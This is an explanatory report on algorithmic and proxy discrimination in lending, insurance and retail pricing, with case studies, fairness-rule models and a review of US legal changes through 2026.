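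If the score fails the test, the analyst looks for the variables responsible by giving every borrower the same value of one variable, leaving the others unchanged, and repeating the test. If the score now passes, that variable is a likely source of the unfairness. The lender can then remove it or limit its influence, and weigh the improvement in fairness against the loss of accuracy.

The method would identify smoking if applied to the 589 health policies with demographic parity as the standard, because giving everyone the same smoking status would make all prices equal. It would not separate the part of the surcharge that reflects smoking from the part that acts as a proxy for gender, so an insurer that dropped the variable would lose both. The method is more useful when a model has dozens of inputs and nobody can tell from the list which ones matter.

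Another option is to adjust the whole model instead of particular inputs. Fu, Huang and Singh (2021), in *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias*, tested this on Prosper, an American peer-to-peer site where individual investors fund strangers' loans. Their algorithm predicted default better than the investors did. Using it to choose loans would have raised investors' returns and funded more borrowers with few alternatives. But the algorithm showed signs of bias by race and gender, even though neither was an input. After they corrected for the bias, it was less accurate but still chose loans better than the investors did.

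### Testing the prices instead of the inputs

Gillis concludes that regulators should examine the prices a model produces. The lender would choose its inputs and algorithm, and the regulator would then run the model on its own file of hypothetical borrowers whose race it knows. The regulator could do this before anyone borrows, whereas a human loan officer's prices exist only once customers have received them. The regulator could also keep its file secret so that lenders couldn't tailor their models to it.

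Gillis suggests checking whether similar borrowers pay the same regardless of race, which is close to conditional demographic parity, and whether a new model widens or narrows the racial gap relative to the model it replaces. The machine-learning model that Fuster and colleagues studied would widen the gap in interest rates but narrow it in approvals, so a regulator would have to decide which matters more.

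Gillis deliberately does not define how large a gap is too large, because the answer depends on the purpose of discrimination law. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, treats this as a weakness in testing outcomes, because whoever sets the limit must decide how much of a racial gap is an acceptable difference between people and how much is discrimination. Programmers already make similar decisions when they choose which variables count as proxies for race, and the article argues that these are political choices that statistics can't settle.

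### The defence of true default risk

Many economists and lenders hold that a gap in loan prices that reflects true default risk isn't discrimination, because each borrower pays what the loan is expected to cost. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a version of this argument in a comment on a federal housing rule, *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard*. It wants lenders to be able to defend against a disparate impact claim by showing that the protected group's risk-adjusted default rate is higher than other borrowers'. It reasons that if a lender demanded more of minority applicants, its minority borrowers would default less than others with similar loans.

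This test would catch the race-blind lender in the college example. Minority borrowers without a degree default at 10.75% and white borrowers without one at 13%, yet they pay the same rate, so the lender has no defence. But the test would miss proxy discrimination. In the health portfolio, women cost more than they pay whether or not they smoke. An insurer could cite that in its defence, even though most of the smoking surcharge is proxy discrimination.

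The evidence supports the defence for some of the gap in mortgage rates. Race added little to the default predictions in the models Fuster and colleagues studied, so most of the difference in predicted risk came from permitted inputs that predict default for everybody. Dropping race from such a model reduces its accuracy only slightly, and a rule against proxies would change few prices.

The defence that lenders are charging for risk fails for the gap that Bartlett and colleagues measured, because the lenders didn't bear the risk. If their estimate is right, minority borrowers paid hundreds of millions of dollars extra each year for reasons unrelated to default. The evidence from credit scores also weakens the defence, since a lender can't show that it charges for true risk when its measure of risk is less accurate for one group than another.

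Even when lenders predict default accurately, people disagree about whether they should charge more for risk that discrimination caused. Gillis calls an input such as income a "biased world" input when it correctly records the result of earlier discrimination. If employers underpay women, women's lower incomes make their loans riskier, and a lender that charges them more has measured the risk correctly. A lender that ignored the difference would have to recover the cost from other borrowers. The true-risk defence treats the lender as responsible only for its own predictions. People who want lending to stop passing on the effects of past discrimination reject that limit, however accurate the default model is.

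## Online and retail prices fitted to the customer

A mortgage lender can defend a price gap by showing that borrowers who pay more also default more. A shop cannot use this defence when an item costs it the same to supply to every customer. If it charges two customers different prices, it does so because it expects them to react differently to a high price. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, contrast this "value-based" pricing with risk-based pricing and note that no clear anti-discrimination principles govern it.

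For a customer with permitted characteristics x, the seller looks for the price p that maximises

(p − c) · B(p | x),

where c is the cost of supplying the item and B(p | x) is the share of such customers who would buy at that price. Like the unawareness price, B is an average over the protected groups, weighted by their shares among customers with characteristics x. A seller that has never recorded anyone's race therefore still learns how the group that most often has those characteristics responds to prices. In insurance, a proxy raises the price for people who resemble a costly group. Here it raises the price for people who resemble a group that keeps buying when the price goes up.

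Customers may accept a high price because they are rich or because they have few other options. *Algorithmic Price Personalization* criticises economists for assuming that algorithms charge the rich more, when some algorithms have charged poor customers more because they had fewer options. In 2012, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the office retailer Staples varied its online prices by zip code, apparently according to the distance to a rival's shop. People in lower-income zip codes saw the higher prices, according to ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review*. Gillis (2025) argues in *"Price Discrimination" Discrimination* that lenders who charge by willingness to pay can exploit vulnerable borrowers, and that the usual focus on credit risk overlooks this.

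### Tutoring prices by zip code

The Princeton Review, an American company that prepares students for the SAT college admissions test, used to ask visitors to its website for their zip code before quoting a price. In August 2015, Harvard students Vafa, Haigh and colleagues used a program they had written to request a quote for each of 32,989 zip codes. *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service* reports that the same 24 hours of online tutoring cost $2,760 in 74% of zip codes, $3,000 in 18% and $3,240 in 8%. The students did not know why the prices differed.

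ProPublica's reporters then matched the prices of a more expensive package, which ran from $6,600 to $8,400, to census data for 26,892 areas. Larson, Mattu and Angwin, in *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, found that Asians were 1.8 times as likely as other people to live where the company quoted one of the higher prices. Asians made up 4.9% of the American population but more than 8% of those areas. Income did not explain the difference, as the ratio was 2.2 in areas with below-average incomes and 1.4 in richer areas. In one zip code in Flushing, New York, 70.5% of residents were Asian and the median household income was $41,884, yet the company quoted families there its highest price and families in affluent parts of Dallas its lowest.

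In the Princeton Review study, Asians were almost twice as likely as other groups to get a higher quote, and the highest quote was 27% above the lowest. *Revisiting Price Discrimination at the Princeton Review* (Sweeney, 2019), a plan for repeating the study, misstates this by describing Asians as likely to pay almost twice as much as other groups.

The Princeton Review replied that it set four prices "based solely on the geographical region", and that its regions were whole cities or states, never neighbourhoods. In its *Official Statement Regarding Pricing*, it attributes the differences to the cost of hiring good tutors and to local competition. It told ProPublica that the expensive areas also had more journalists, bankers and Democratic voters, and that calling such incidental differences discrimination misconstrued the word. On its website, the company denies that certain groups pay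 more, saying it considers only where a family lives. Goldman Sachs gave the same kind of answer about its credit card.

The students assumed that online tutoring uses the same tutors everywhere, so its cost can't depend on the customer's address. The company says it matches each customer with a local tutor, who may teach at the customer's home or online. If so, a lesson costs more to supply in New York than in Oklahoma City, and that would justify part of the price gap, though not the part due to local competition. Nobody outside the company can tell how large each part is.

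In the company's favour, its regions were too coarse for prices to respond to the make-up of a neighbourhood, so the gap must arise because Asian Americans are more likely to live in expensive places. Larson and colleagues got consistent results after removing the New York area, but their analysis still included California, where the company quoted $7,200 in much of the state, one step above its lowest price.

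*Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) cites a finding that East Asian Americans are 1.5 times as likely to buy commercial test preparation. An algorithm that set its price by zip code would find strong demand in Flushing, a New York neighborhood with a large East Asian population, and raise the price there, with no data on race and no difference in cost.

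### Ride fares in Chicago

Uber and Lyft charge by distance and time, and raise fares in parts of a city where requests exceed the supply of nearby drivers, which Uber calls a surge. They don't need to know a rider's race to do this.

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to publish anonymised records of their trips. Pandey and Caliskan (2020), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, started with 100 million of these records from November 2018 to September 2019 and kept about 68 million after removing shared rides and incomplete records. Each record includes the fare, the duration, and the census tracts (neighbourhoods of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people) where the trip began and ended, but no information about the rider.

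They calculated the average fare per mile in each tract and compared tracts using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For the share of non-white residents, for example, they split the tracts into two groups at a series of thresholds, calculated d for each split, and took a weighted average. The table gives their figures for the tracts where trips ended, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means a higher value in tracts with more residents from the named group.

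| Residents | Ride-hailing fare per mile | Travel time per mile | Trips per square metre | Taxi fare per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 0.32 | 0.31 | −0.23 | not significant |
| Below the poverty line | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.26 | not significant |
| Over 40 | −0.69 | −0.70 | −0.38 | −0.52 |
| High school education or less | not significant | not significant | −0.69 | −0.41 |

Ride-hailing fares were higher in tracts with more non-white or poor residents, though both effects are small and nobody has converted them into dollars. The largest effect was for age, with higher fares in neighbourhoods with younger residents. Taxi fares had no significant link with race or poverty, but the comparison is rough because the taxi data covered 820 tracts and the ride-hailing data covered 1,159.

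Travel time may explain the fare gap, and the published analysis does not rule this out. In each row, the effect on ride-hailing fares is close to the effect on time per mile. Trips that end in tracts with more non-white residents are slower, and the fare includes a charge for time, which is a real cost to the driver. Comparing fares between trips of similar speed would show how much of the gap remains, but Pandey and Caliskan did not do this.

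Busier tracts had much higher fares, so demand should have made fares lower in tracts with more non-white or poor residents, which had fewer trips. Fares there were higher instead. Pandey and Caliskan suspect a shortage of drivers. Uber lets drivers choose a destination twice a day, and both companies pay them bonuses for working in particular zones, which can draw them away from others. Fares were also higher in tracts with more crime, which some drivers avoid. If drivers avoid a neighbourhood out of prejudice against the people who live there, the surge formula raises fares there without using any information about race.

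The companies could test this because they have records of every request and every driver's position. The public data lists only completed rides, so a neighbourhood where many people gave up waiting looks like one where few people wanted to travel. It also can't show what riders of different races pay. A white visitor and a black resident who travel to the same tract at the same moment may well pay the same fare. Only 14% of the rides were in mostly non-white neighbourhoods.

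### One price for two groups

Retailers can base prices on more than zip codes. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *My Money Is Good Here*, the grocery chain Kroger experimented in 2019 with video analytics that targeted coupons by customers' demographics, and later ended the pilot. A regulator could forbid sellers to use the protected attribute in such pricing, or allow its use but require equal prices across groups. Economists have modelled both rules, and in several models the first, fairness through unawareness, hurts the group it is meant to protect.

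The simplest case is a seller that knows only each customer's group, so a ban on using it leaves one price for everyone. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an item that costs 60 cents to supply. Customers in a low-valuation group, who make up 35% of the total, will pay up to $1, and the rest will pay up to $4.50, with the maximum prices spread evenly within each group. If the seller can price by group, it charges the low-valuation group 80 cents and the other group $2.55. Under the ban, it charges everyone $2.55 because the second group is so much more profitable. A fifth of the low-valuation group bought the item at 80 cents, but none of them buy it at $2.55. The other group pays the same price as before, so the ban benefits no one.

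A milder rule, which only requires the seller to narrow the price gap, works better here. The seller raises the lower price a little and cuts the higher one by more, and total welfare (profit plus what customers gain) rises. In this example, welfare keeps rising until the gap has shrunk by about a fifth, with prices of roughly 91 cents and $2.29. Beyond that point, the seller earns more by abandoning the low-valuation group. Cohen and colleagues find that the risk of this happening grows as the high-valuation group becomes larger or richer compared with the other.

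### Banning the attribute or equalising the average

Most sellers know other things about their customers that can stand in for race or gender when a ban prevents sellers from using those attributes directly. *Algorithmic Pricing with Protected Consumer Characteristics* compares two rules. "Ban" prohibits the use of race or gender, while "Parity" allows the seller to use everything but requires the average price to be the same in each group.

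In an invented example, a company sells a download that costs nothing to supply. It has 240 customers from a majority group and 60 from a minority. The most that each customer will pay is spread evenly between zero and a limit, which is £60 for the 60 majority customers in the city, £20 for the 180 majority customers in the countryside, and £30 for the minority customers, who all live in the city. The most profitable price for each of these three sets on its own is therefore half its limit. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay, added up across all buyers.

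| | Parity | Ban | Both rules at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for the minority | £15 | £20 | £12.50 |
| Price for the majority in the city | £30 | £20 | £12.50 |
| Price for the majority in the countryside | £10 | £10 | £12.50 |
| Average price, majority | £15 | £12.50 | £12.50 |
| Seller's profit | £2,250 | £2,100 | £1,875 |
| Minority's consumer surplus | £225 | £100 | £306 |
| Majority's consumer surplus | £900 | £1,250 | £1,381 |

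Parity in average prices costs this seller nothing, since the prices it would choose anyway already average £15 in both groups. The ban creates a gap. Among the majority, a city address is a sign of higher willingness to pay, and under the ban the seller uses it to set prices for the minority too. The minority's price rises from £15 to £20, a third of them buy instead of half, and their surplus falls by more than half. The seller's profit also falls. Only majority customers in the city gain, paying £20 instead of £30 because the seller now sets one price for them and their less wealthy neighbours.

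The result reverses if the minority is the group willing to pay more. If the minority had the £60 maximum and the majority in the city the £30 one, a seller free to use the group would charge the minority £30, and the ban would lower this to £20. In general, a ban moves each customer's price towards the price that suits customers with similar data. It protects those who would pay more than similar customers, such as people with no other shop nearby, and harms those who would pay less.

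Even in this reversed case, Parity does more for the minority than the ban. The cheapest way for the seller to equalise the averages is to cut the minority's price to about £12.90 and raise the others slightly, because the minority is small and its price is the outlier. But the seller earns £1,929, less than the £2,100 it earns under the ban. *Algorithmic Pricing with Protected Consumer Characteristics* shows that both the firm and consumers can do better under Parity when group membership makes the seller's other data more informative, especially if the protected group is small and more exposed to targeted prices.

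Kallus and Zhou study a seller that must equalise the averages and is also forbidden to use the attribute, as in the last column of the table. The seller earns less than under Parity alone, and some customers in both groups can pay more. Suppose that groups A and B are equally large, and that 80% of A and 20% of B own an expensive phone. The seller's best price in both groups is £20 for owners and £10 for everyone else, so group A pays £18 on average and group B £12. A seller that can use the group equalises the averages by taking £3 off every price in group A and adding £3 to every price in group B. A seller that can't use the group can equalise them only by charging everyone £15. People without the phone pay £15 in that case, compared with £7 in group A and £13 in group B when the seller can use the group.

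Owners of the phone gain when the seller ignores the protected attribute. This includes the few owners in group B, who would otherwise pay £23. Kallus and Zhou go too far in saying that the group with the lower prices would uniformly prefer the seller to use the attribute. In their model, each group's average price is the same either way, so if some members gain, others must lose.

### Equal distributions of prices

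A seller can also easily evade a rule about averages. In the reversed example, a seller that wanted to charge the minority £30 could quote one of the 180 countryside customers £4,510. This would raise the majority's average to £30 and lose the seller £5 in expected sales.

Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, examine a rule that blocks this trick by requiring the same distribution of prices in both groups among customers who cost the same to serve. In their model, the seller knows the most each customer would pay and, without the rule, would charge exactly that, leaving customers no surplus.

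Strack and Yang show that the most profitable way to obey the rule is to pair each customer in one group with a customer in the other and charge both the same price. When the two value the item similarly, the seller charges the lower amount and both buy. With no supply costs and groups of equal size, a pair who would pay £10 and £12 are charged £10, and the second saves £2. The seller pairs the customers willing to pay most with people in the other group who would pay very little, and charges the higher amount. A pair who would pay £30 and £4 are charged £30, and the second buys nothing. The seller loses only the £4 sale, and the distribution of prices stays equal across the two groups.

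Customers in the middle therefore gain in both groups, while some at the bottom lose access. Either group can come out ahead. As one group grows, the seller fits prices more closely to that group and leaves its members less surplus. A stricter version of the rule also requires the prices people pay and the share who buy to match across groups. It helps the group with higher valuations and hurts the other.

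This pairing requires knowing which group each customer belongs to, so a seller that follows fairness through unawareness can't do it. *Ethical Bandits* describes a related problem in digital marketing, where an algorithm tries out several offers and shows more and more people whichever sells best. When the algorithm has no demographic data, the offer that sells best tends to be the one that suits the majority, so banning that data can worsen the treatment of minority customers.

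### A fair cost model and an unfair premium

Insurers estimate what a customer will cost, then add a markup that can depend on how likely the customer is to leave for a rival. The industry calls the second step price optimisation. Many American states have banned it in personal insurance since 2015. Since January 2022, British home and motor insurers may not charge renewing customers more than new ones.

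The repairs for proxy discrimination that Lindholm and colleagues and others propose apply to the first step. Huang, in *When algorithms set your premium*, explains that this may not be enough because an insurer can charge higher markups to a lower-risk group that is less likely to shop around, and so recover the difference. Suppose that an insurer has equal numbers of women and men, that women cost it £300 a year and men £360, and that women compare fewer quotes. The insurer adds £40 for customers whose behaviour is typical of women and £30 for those whose behaviour is typical of men. For simplicity, behaviour matches gender exactly in this example.

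| Method | Women's price | Men's price | Women's markup over true cost | Men's markup over true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cost estimates | £340 | £390 | £40 | £30 |
| One cost estimate of £330 for both | £370 | £360 | £70 | £0 |
| One price for both | £365 | £365 | £65 | £5 |

The cost model in the second row treats men and women identically, yet women pay £10 more than men despite costing £60 less. An auditor who checked only the cost model would approve it. Charging both groups the same price removes that gap but leaves women paying £65 above their cost and men £5 above theirs. No method equalises both prices and markups, because the two groups' costs differ.

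Huang, Shimao and co-authors measured these effects with French motor insurance data. According to slides from the All Actuaries Summit (2024), they modelled the cost of 100,000 policies from 2009 and 2010, simulated how customers would respond to prices, and calculated the profit-maximising premiums. Women paid lower prices than men on average but higher markups. Applying fairness rules to the cost model narrowed the price gap but widened the markup gap. Demographic parity in prices closed the price gap but made the markup gap very large. *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2026) reports the same tension between prices and markups in two French datasets.

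Huang says in UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* that a fall of less than 1% in the accuracy of cost predictions can reduce an insurer's profit by 3% to over 4%, with some customers gaining and others losing. The small loss of accuracy from removing gender or its proxies may therefore reduce profit by a larger percentage than it reduces accuracy.

The effect of banning price optimisation to address markups depends on competition. In the simulations, a ban reduced both profit and consumer welfare when the insurer was a monopoly, but could make both men and women better off when insurers competed. The simulations use estimates of how customers react to prices from other studies, not from the French policyholders. If French women shop around more than the model assumes, their markups would be smaller.

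Checking markups requires each insurer's own estimate of what a customer will cost. The British regulator had those estimates when it compared motor premiums across neighbourhoods. Any higher markup in areas with more ethnic minority residents should therefore be part of the £28 difference it could not explain, about 4% of the average premium.

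## American rules: checking inputs, testing outcomes, banning personal data

American lenders, insurers and shops face quite different laws, even if they all leave race out of their pricing models. The rules for lenders mainly cover the inputs they use. Colorado and New York also expect insurers to examine how their prices affect different groups. In 2026, several states and cities went further with shops and moved to bar them from basing prices on any personal data.

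### What a lender may not consider

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Regulation B, which implements the Act, enforces much of this ban by restricting the information lenders may use. Lenders may not consider race or sex when they price a loan, and outside mortgage lending they generally may not ask an applicant's race. A statistically sound scoring system may, however, use age, as long as age never counts against applicants aged 62 or over.

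Regulation B also recognised an "effects test" from 1977 until 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts its history. The test came from Supreme Court cases about employment, above all *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required a high school diploma for jobs that people without one did well. The requirement shut out far more black workers than white workers. In credit, the test made lenders liable for disparate impact even if they had no data on applicants' race.

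### The housing department's shield for models

The Fair Housing Act covers home loans as well as sales and rentals, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enforces it. Under HUD's 2013 rule, a borrower could challenge a neutral practice by showing that it hurt a protected group. The lender then had to prove that the practice served a substantial and legitimate interest. If the lender proved this, the borrower could still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

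In August 2019, HUD proposed letting lenders avoid this procedure when a claim concerned a model. A lender could defeat the claim by listing the model's main inputs and showing that none was a substitute or close proxy for a protected attribute and that the model predicted credit risk or something similarly valid. It could also win by showing that a recognised outside company had built the model and chosen its inputs, or that a neutral expert had examined the model and found it sound and free of close proxies. The R Street Institute commented on this proposal.

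Civil rights groups and many computer scientists objected. The check examined inputs one at a time, but proxies often work in combination. In Gillis's simulated lender, the ordinary loan variables together identified Black applicants better than zip codes did, though few people would call any one of them a close proxy for race. HUD also gave no threshold for what counted as a close proxy. A borrower whose claim failed because of the outside-company defence had no obvious party left to sue, since the company that built the model had neither refused the loan nor set its price.

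Such a shield would probably have protected the credit scores that the FTC studied in car insurance. African Americans make up about 22% of the drivers in the lowest tenth of scores, so a low score is a weak sign of race. The scores raised African Americans' predicted cost by 10%, and proxying explained about a ninth of that rise. The shield would therefore matter little to someone who objects only to proxying, but it would have left anyone who objects to the whole rise without a claim.

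HUD dropped all three defences from its final rule of September 2020 and replaced them with a defence for practices that predict an outcome. The new defence applied only if the outcome itself did not fall more heavily on the protected group than on similar people outside it, which is close to R Street's default-rate argument. A federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the rule the following month, and in 2023 HUD went back to the 2013 version.

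### Colorado's test that nobody has to run yet

Colorado's 2021 law, SB 21-169, regulates outcomes by barring insurers from using external consumer data in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, religion, disability and several other characteristics. External data, such as credit scores, shopping habits and home ownership, is information beyond an insurer's traditional rating factors. Using it is unfair discrimination if the data correlates with a protected attribute, the result is disproportionately bad for people with that attribute, and the harm exceeds what the data's link to losses and costs justifies.

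The last condition makes the law more favorable to insurers than a simple comparison of group averages would be. The condition can also let a proxy go undetected, as can the default-rate test that R Street proposed for lenders.

In September 2023, Colorado's Division of Insurance published a draft of the tests, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023) describes the draft as part of a broader effort to put the 2021 law into practice. The draft covered life insurers and worked in stages.

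The insurer would first estimate each applicant's race from first name, surname and address, using the method that Xin, Hooker and Huang later checked against North Carolina's voter records. It would then run one regression on approvals and another on premiums per $1,000 of cover, controlling for factors such as age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of the policy. A gap between white applicants and another group would count only if it was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% for premiums. An insurer with such a gap would then test its individual variables to find the ones responsible.

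The 5% threshold would have let some larger gaps through. Suppose white customers pay $2.00 a year for each $1,000 of cover and Black customers pay $2.14, a gap of 7%. The North Carolina figures suggest that guessing race from names and addresses hides about a third of a gap when the price doesn't depend on where people live. The insurer would then measure a gap of roughly 4.5% and stop testing. If its external data included location, the errors could instead make a small gap look large.

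Tests for statistical significance cannot show why the limit should be 5% rather than 3% or 10%. The other common limit, a ratio of 0.80, comes from federal hiring guidelines of 1978, which treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign. Huang and Hooker used both limits in their audit of Illinois car insurers, none of which passed.

The Colorado Division of Insurance has never adopted the tests. It did adopt *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements*, known as Regulation 10-1-1, which requires insurers to set up policies and oversight for their external data and models. The regulation first covered life insurance and now also covers car and health insurance. It requires insurers to describe their testing in an annual report, but the Division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* waived that requirement for life insurers because the Division had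 not prescribed any tests. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver also covers car and health insurers and lasts until the Division adopts testing rules. Colorado insurers must therefore have a process for preventing unfair discrimination, and the prohibition itself applies to them, but no one has told them how large a gap counts as unfair discrimination.

### New York's questions for insurers

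New York's Department of Financial Services took a looser approach in a July 2024 insurance circular that set no numerical limit. Under the circular, an insurer that prices with external data or artificial intelligence should first check whether doing so disproportionately harms a protected group. If it does, the insurer should look for a legitimate and fair explanation. If it finds one, it should still search for another variable or method that would meet its needs with less harm. These steps resemble HUD's 2013 procedure, except that the insurer follows them before anyone sues.

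Under the circular, an insurer should also be able to show that its external data does not act as a proxy for a protected attribute in a way that leads to unlawful discrimination. The insurer need not ask customers about their race, and may test with the data it has or can reasonably infer. The circular is guidance on existing insurance law and creates no new offence, but the department that wrote it also examines the insurers.

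The Apple Card complaint had already shown the difference between checking inputs and testing outcomes. Goldman Sachs responded by describing the model's inputs. The department analysed the outcomes for nearly 400,000 New York applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. That finding is better evidence than the bank's statement, whatever one thinks of the standard the department applied.

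### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) quotes the order's principle that equal treatment under the law "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the Justice Department deleted the disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money.

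On 14 January, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate impact rules, including the procedure it had restored three years earlier. It reasoned that courts rather than an agency should decide when a practice has an unjustified discriminatory effect. The proposal was still pending in late April, when Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, warned that removing the rules would leave courts without guidance from the agency. A final rule would not end disparate impact claims, because the Supreme Court held by five votes to four in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. An insurers' trade association had challenged the rule soon after HUD adopted it in 2013, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026).

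The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has gone furthest. Its final rule of 22 April 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, took effect on 21 July. It deletes the effects test and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never provided for one. Under the new official comment on proxies, quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), neutral criteria that function as proxies are now unlawful only if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected attribute.

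That wording covers a lender that draws a line around a Black neighbourhood to avoid lending there. It doesn't cover ordinary unawareness pricing, in which proxy discrimination arises unintentionally. The lender in the college example overcharges minority borrowers without a degree, but it complies because it doesn't know their race and doesn't intend to harm them. Under the effects test, borrowers could have asked why it didn't use rent payments or bank records to tell them apart.

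The same rule also restricts special credit programmes, which Regulation B had allowed for groups that lenders had underserved. A for-profit lender may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for one. It can still run programmes aimed at particular areas or income levels, so it may still reach many Black borrowers through their addresses. But its reasons for choosing those criteria matter, because the comment on proxies applies whether the criteria are meant to help a group or hurt it.

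Together, these changes give fairness through unawareness far more weight in federal lending law. As the Bureau now reads the Act, a lender that leaves out race and has no hidden discriminatory purpose has done what federal law requires. The lender also has less reason to test its prices for racial disparities. A disparity would no longer show a violation, but a lender that knew of one and changed nothing might have to explain its motives.

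Lenders can't rely entirely on the Bureau's rule. Private borrowers can sue under the Act, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges do not have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Borrowers have five years to bring a claim, so a loan priced in 2026 could come before a court in 2031, under a different administration. Greenberg Traurig points out that New York and Illinois have their own fair lending laws, which state agencies and courts have read to cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this in a letter on the day the Bureau published its rule.

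### The arguments over the change

The Bureau first argues that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other attributes says nothing about effects. This argument is stronger for credit than it would be for housing, because the credit statute has no phrase like the Fair Housing Act's ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling. That phrase describes a result, and the Supreme Court relied partly on it in the 2015 case.

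NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the change, counts fifty years of agreement among Congress, courts and regulators, including the Bureau itself under three earlier administrations. Twenty-one state attorneys general called the change "arbitrary and capricious" in a joint letter. The old Regulation B relied on the record of Congress's debates, which indicated that members wanted the test from the employment cases to apply to credit. The outcome of any lawsuit may well depend on how much weight the court gives to those debates compared with the words Congress enacted.

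A standard based on intention is also harder to apply to a model than to a loan officer. Investigators can question an officer or read their emails, but a model trained on a million past loans has no intentions to uncover, and the people who trained it may not know which inputs act as proxies for race. If the law covers only intended proxies, it excludes most of the proxies described in the earlier cases.

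The Bureau's constitutional argument extends beyond the credit statute. The Bureau says that disparate impact liability may push lenders into "balancing of race", and it cites the 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard. On this view, a lender that changes its model because Black borrowers are paying too much is treating people according to race, which is disparate treatment. The Court accepted similar reasoning in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out a firefighter promotion exam because hardly any Black candidates had scored well enough. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

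The argument clearly applies to the benchmark that ranks drivers within their own ethnic group, under which two drivers with identical answers could pay different amounts. It is much less convincing against a lender that starts counting rent payments, even if the lender does so with minority borrowers in mind, because the new input makes its predictions more accurate and applies to everyone.

A seller using the discrimination-free price doesn't use the protected attribute to quote a price, but does choose the weights in order to remove a racial or gender effect. Someone who follows *Ricci* could object to that purpose. The reply is that race already affects the unawareness price and that averaging removes the effect. The two sides disagree about which price is the neutral starting point. The reply is mathematically correct, but that may not be enough, because *Ricci* depended on the reason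 for an action. The Supreme Court has not ruled on a case about a pricing model, so Yang and Dobbie's claim that their similar method upholds equal protection remains untested there.

### New York's label and the clause it lost

None of these rules helps shoppers much. On 9 May 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law requiring sellers to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" when an algorithm sets a price from a customer's personal data. Insurers and most financial firms are exempt, and the fine is up to $1,000 per violation. Retailers sued on free speech grounds, but a federal judge upheld the law in October 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025).

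An earlier version would also have banned sellers from using "protected class data" to charge people different prices. The New York State Senate's *Preventing Algorithmic Pricing Discrimination Act* (2025), a separate bill with such a clause, defines this as information that identifies a protected characteristic "directly, in combination, or by implication". That goes well beyond unawareness, because it would cover redundant encodings as well as a column labelled "sex". The Business Council of New York State's *S.3008/A.3008, Part X* objected that ordinary purchases would count. Prenatal vitamins imply pregnancy, infant formula implies something about age, and egg substitutes might imply an allergy serious enough to be a disability.

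The business group's objection was reasonable, because almost any purchase implies something about the buyer, and the clause set no threshold for how strong the implication had to be. HUD's phrase "close proxies" was instead too narrow, because it excused combinations of weak signals. Alston & Bird (2025) report that legislators removed the clause before the governor signed the law, and note that the state's human rights law could still apply to discriminatory prices. Under the remaining law, shoppers learn that their data affected the price, but not which data or whether they paid more because of it. Someone who saw the label next to a high price for online tutoring in Flushing could not tell from it whether a proxy had affected the price.

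### The 2026 bans

In 2026, legislators turned from labels to bans on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) lists the places that have acted.

| Place | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Maryland and Connecticut | bans enacted |
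| New Jersey | ban signed on 23 July |
| Seattle | ban signed in October |
| New York City | council approved a ban by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November; with the mayor for signature |
| New York State | both houses passed a ban in June; the governor has until the end of the year to act |

New York City's bill allows fines of up to $1,000 per violation. New Jersey's law allows penalties of up to $50,000 and lets customers sue for three times their losses, according to Forkast (2026). PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that the state also put a one-year freeze on new electronic shelf labels, which let shops change prices quickly.

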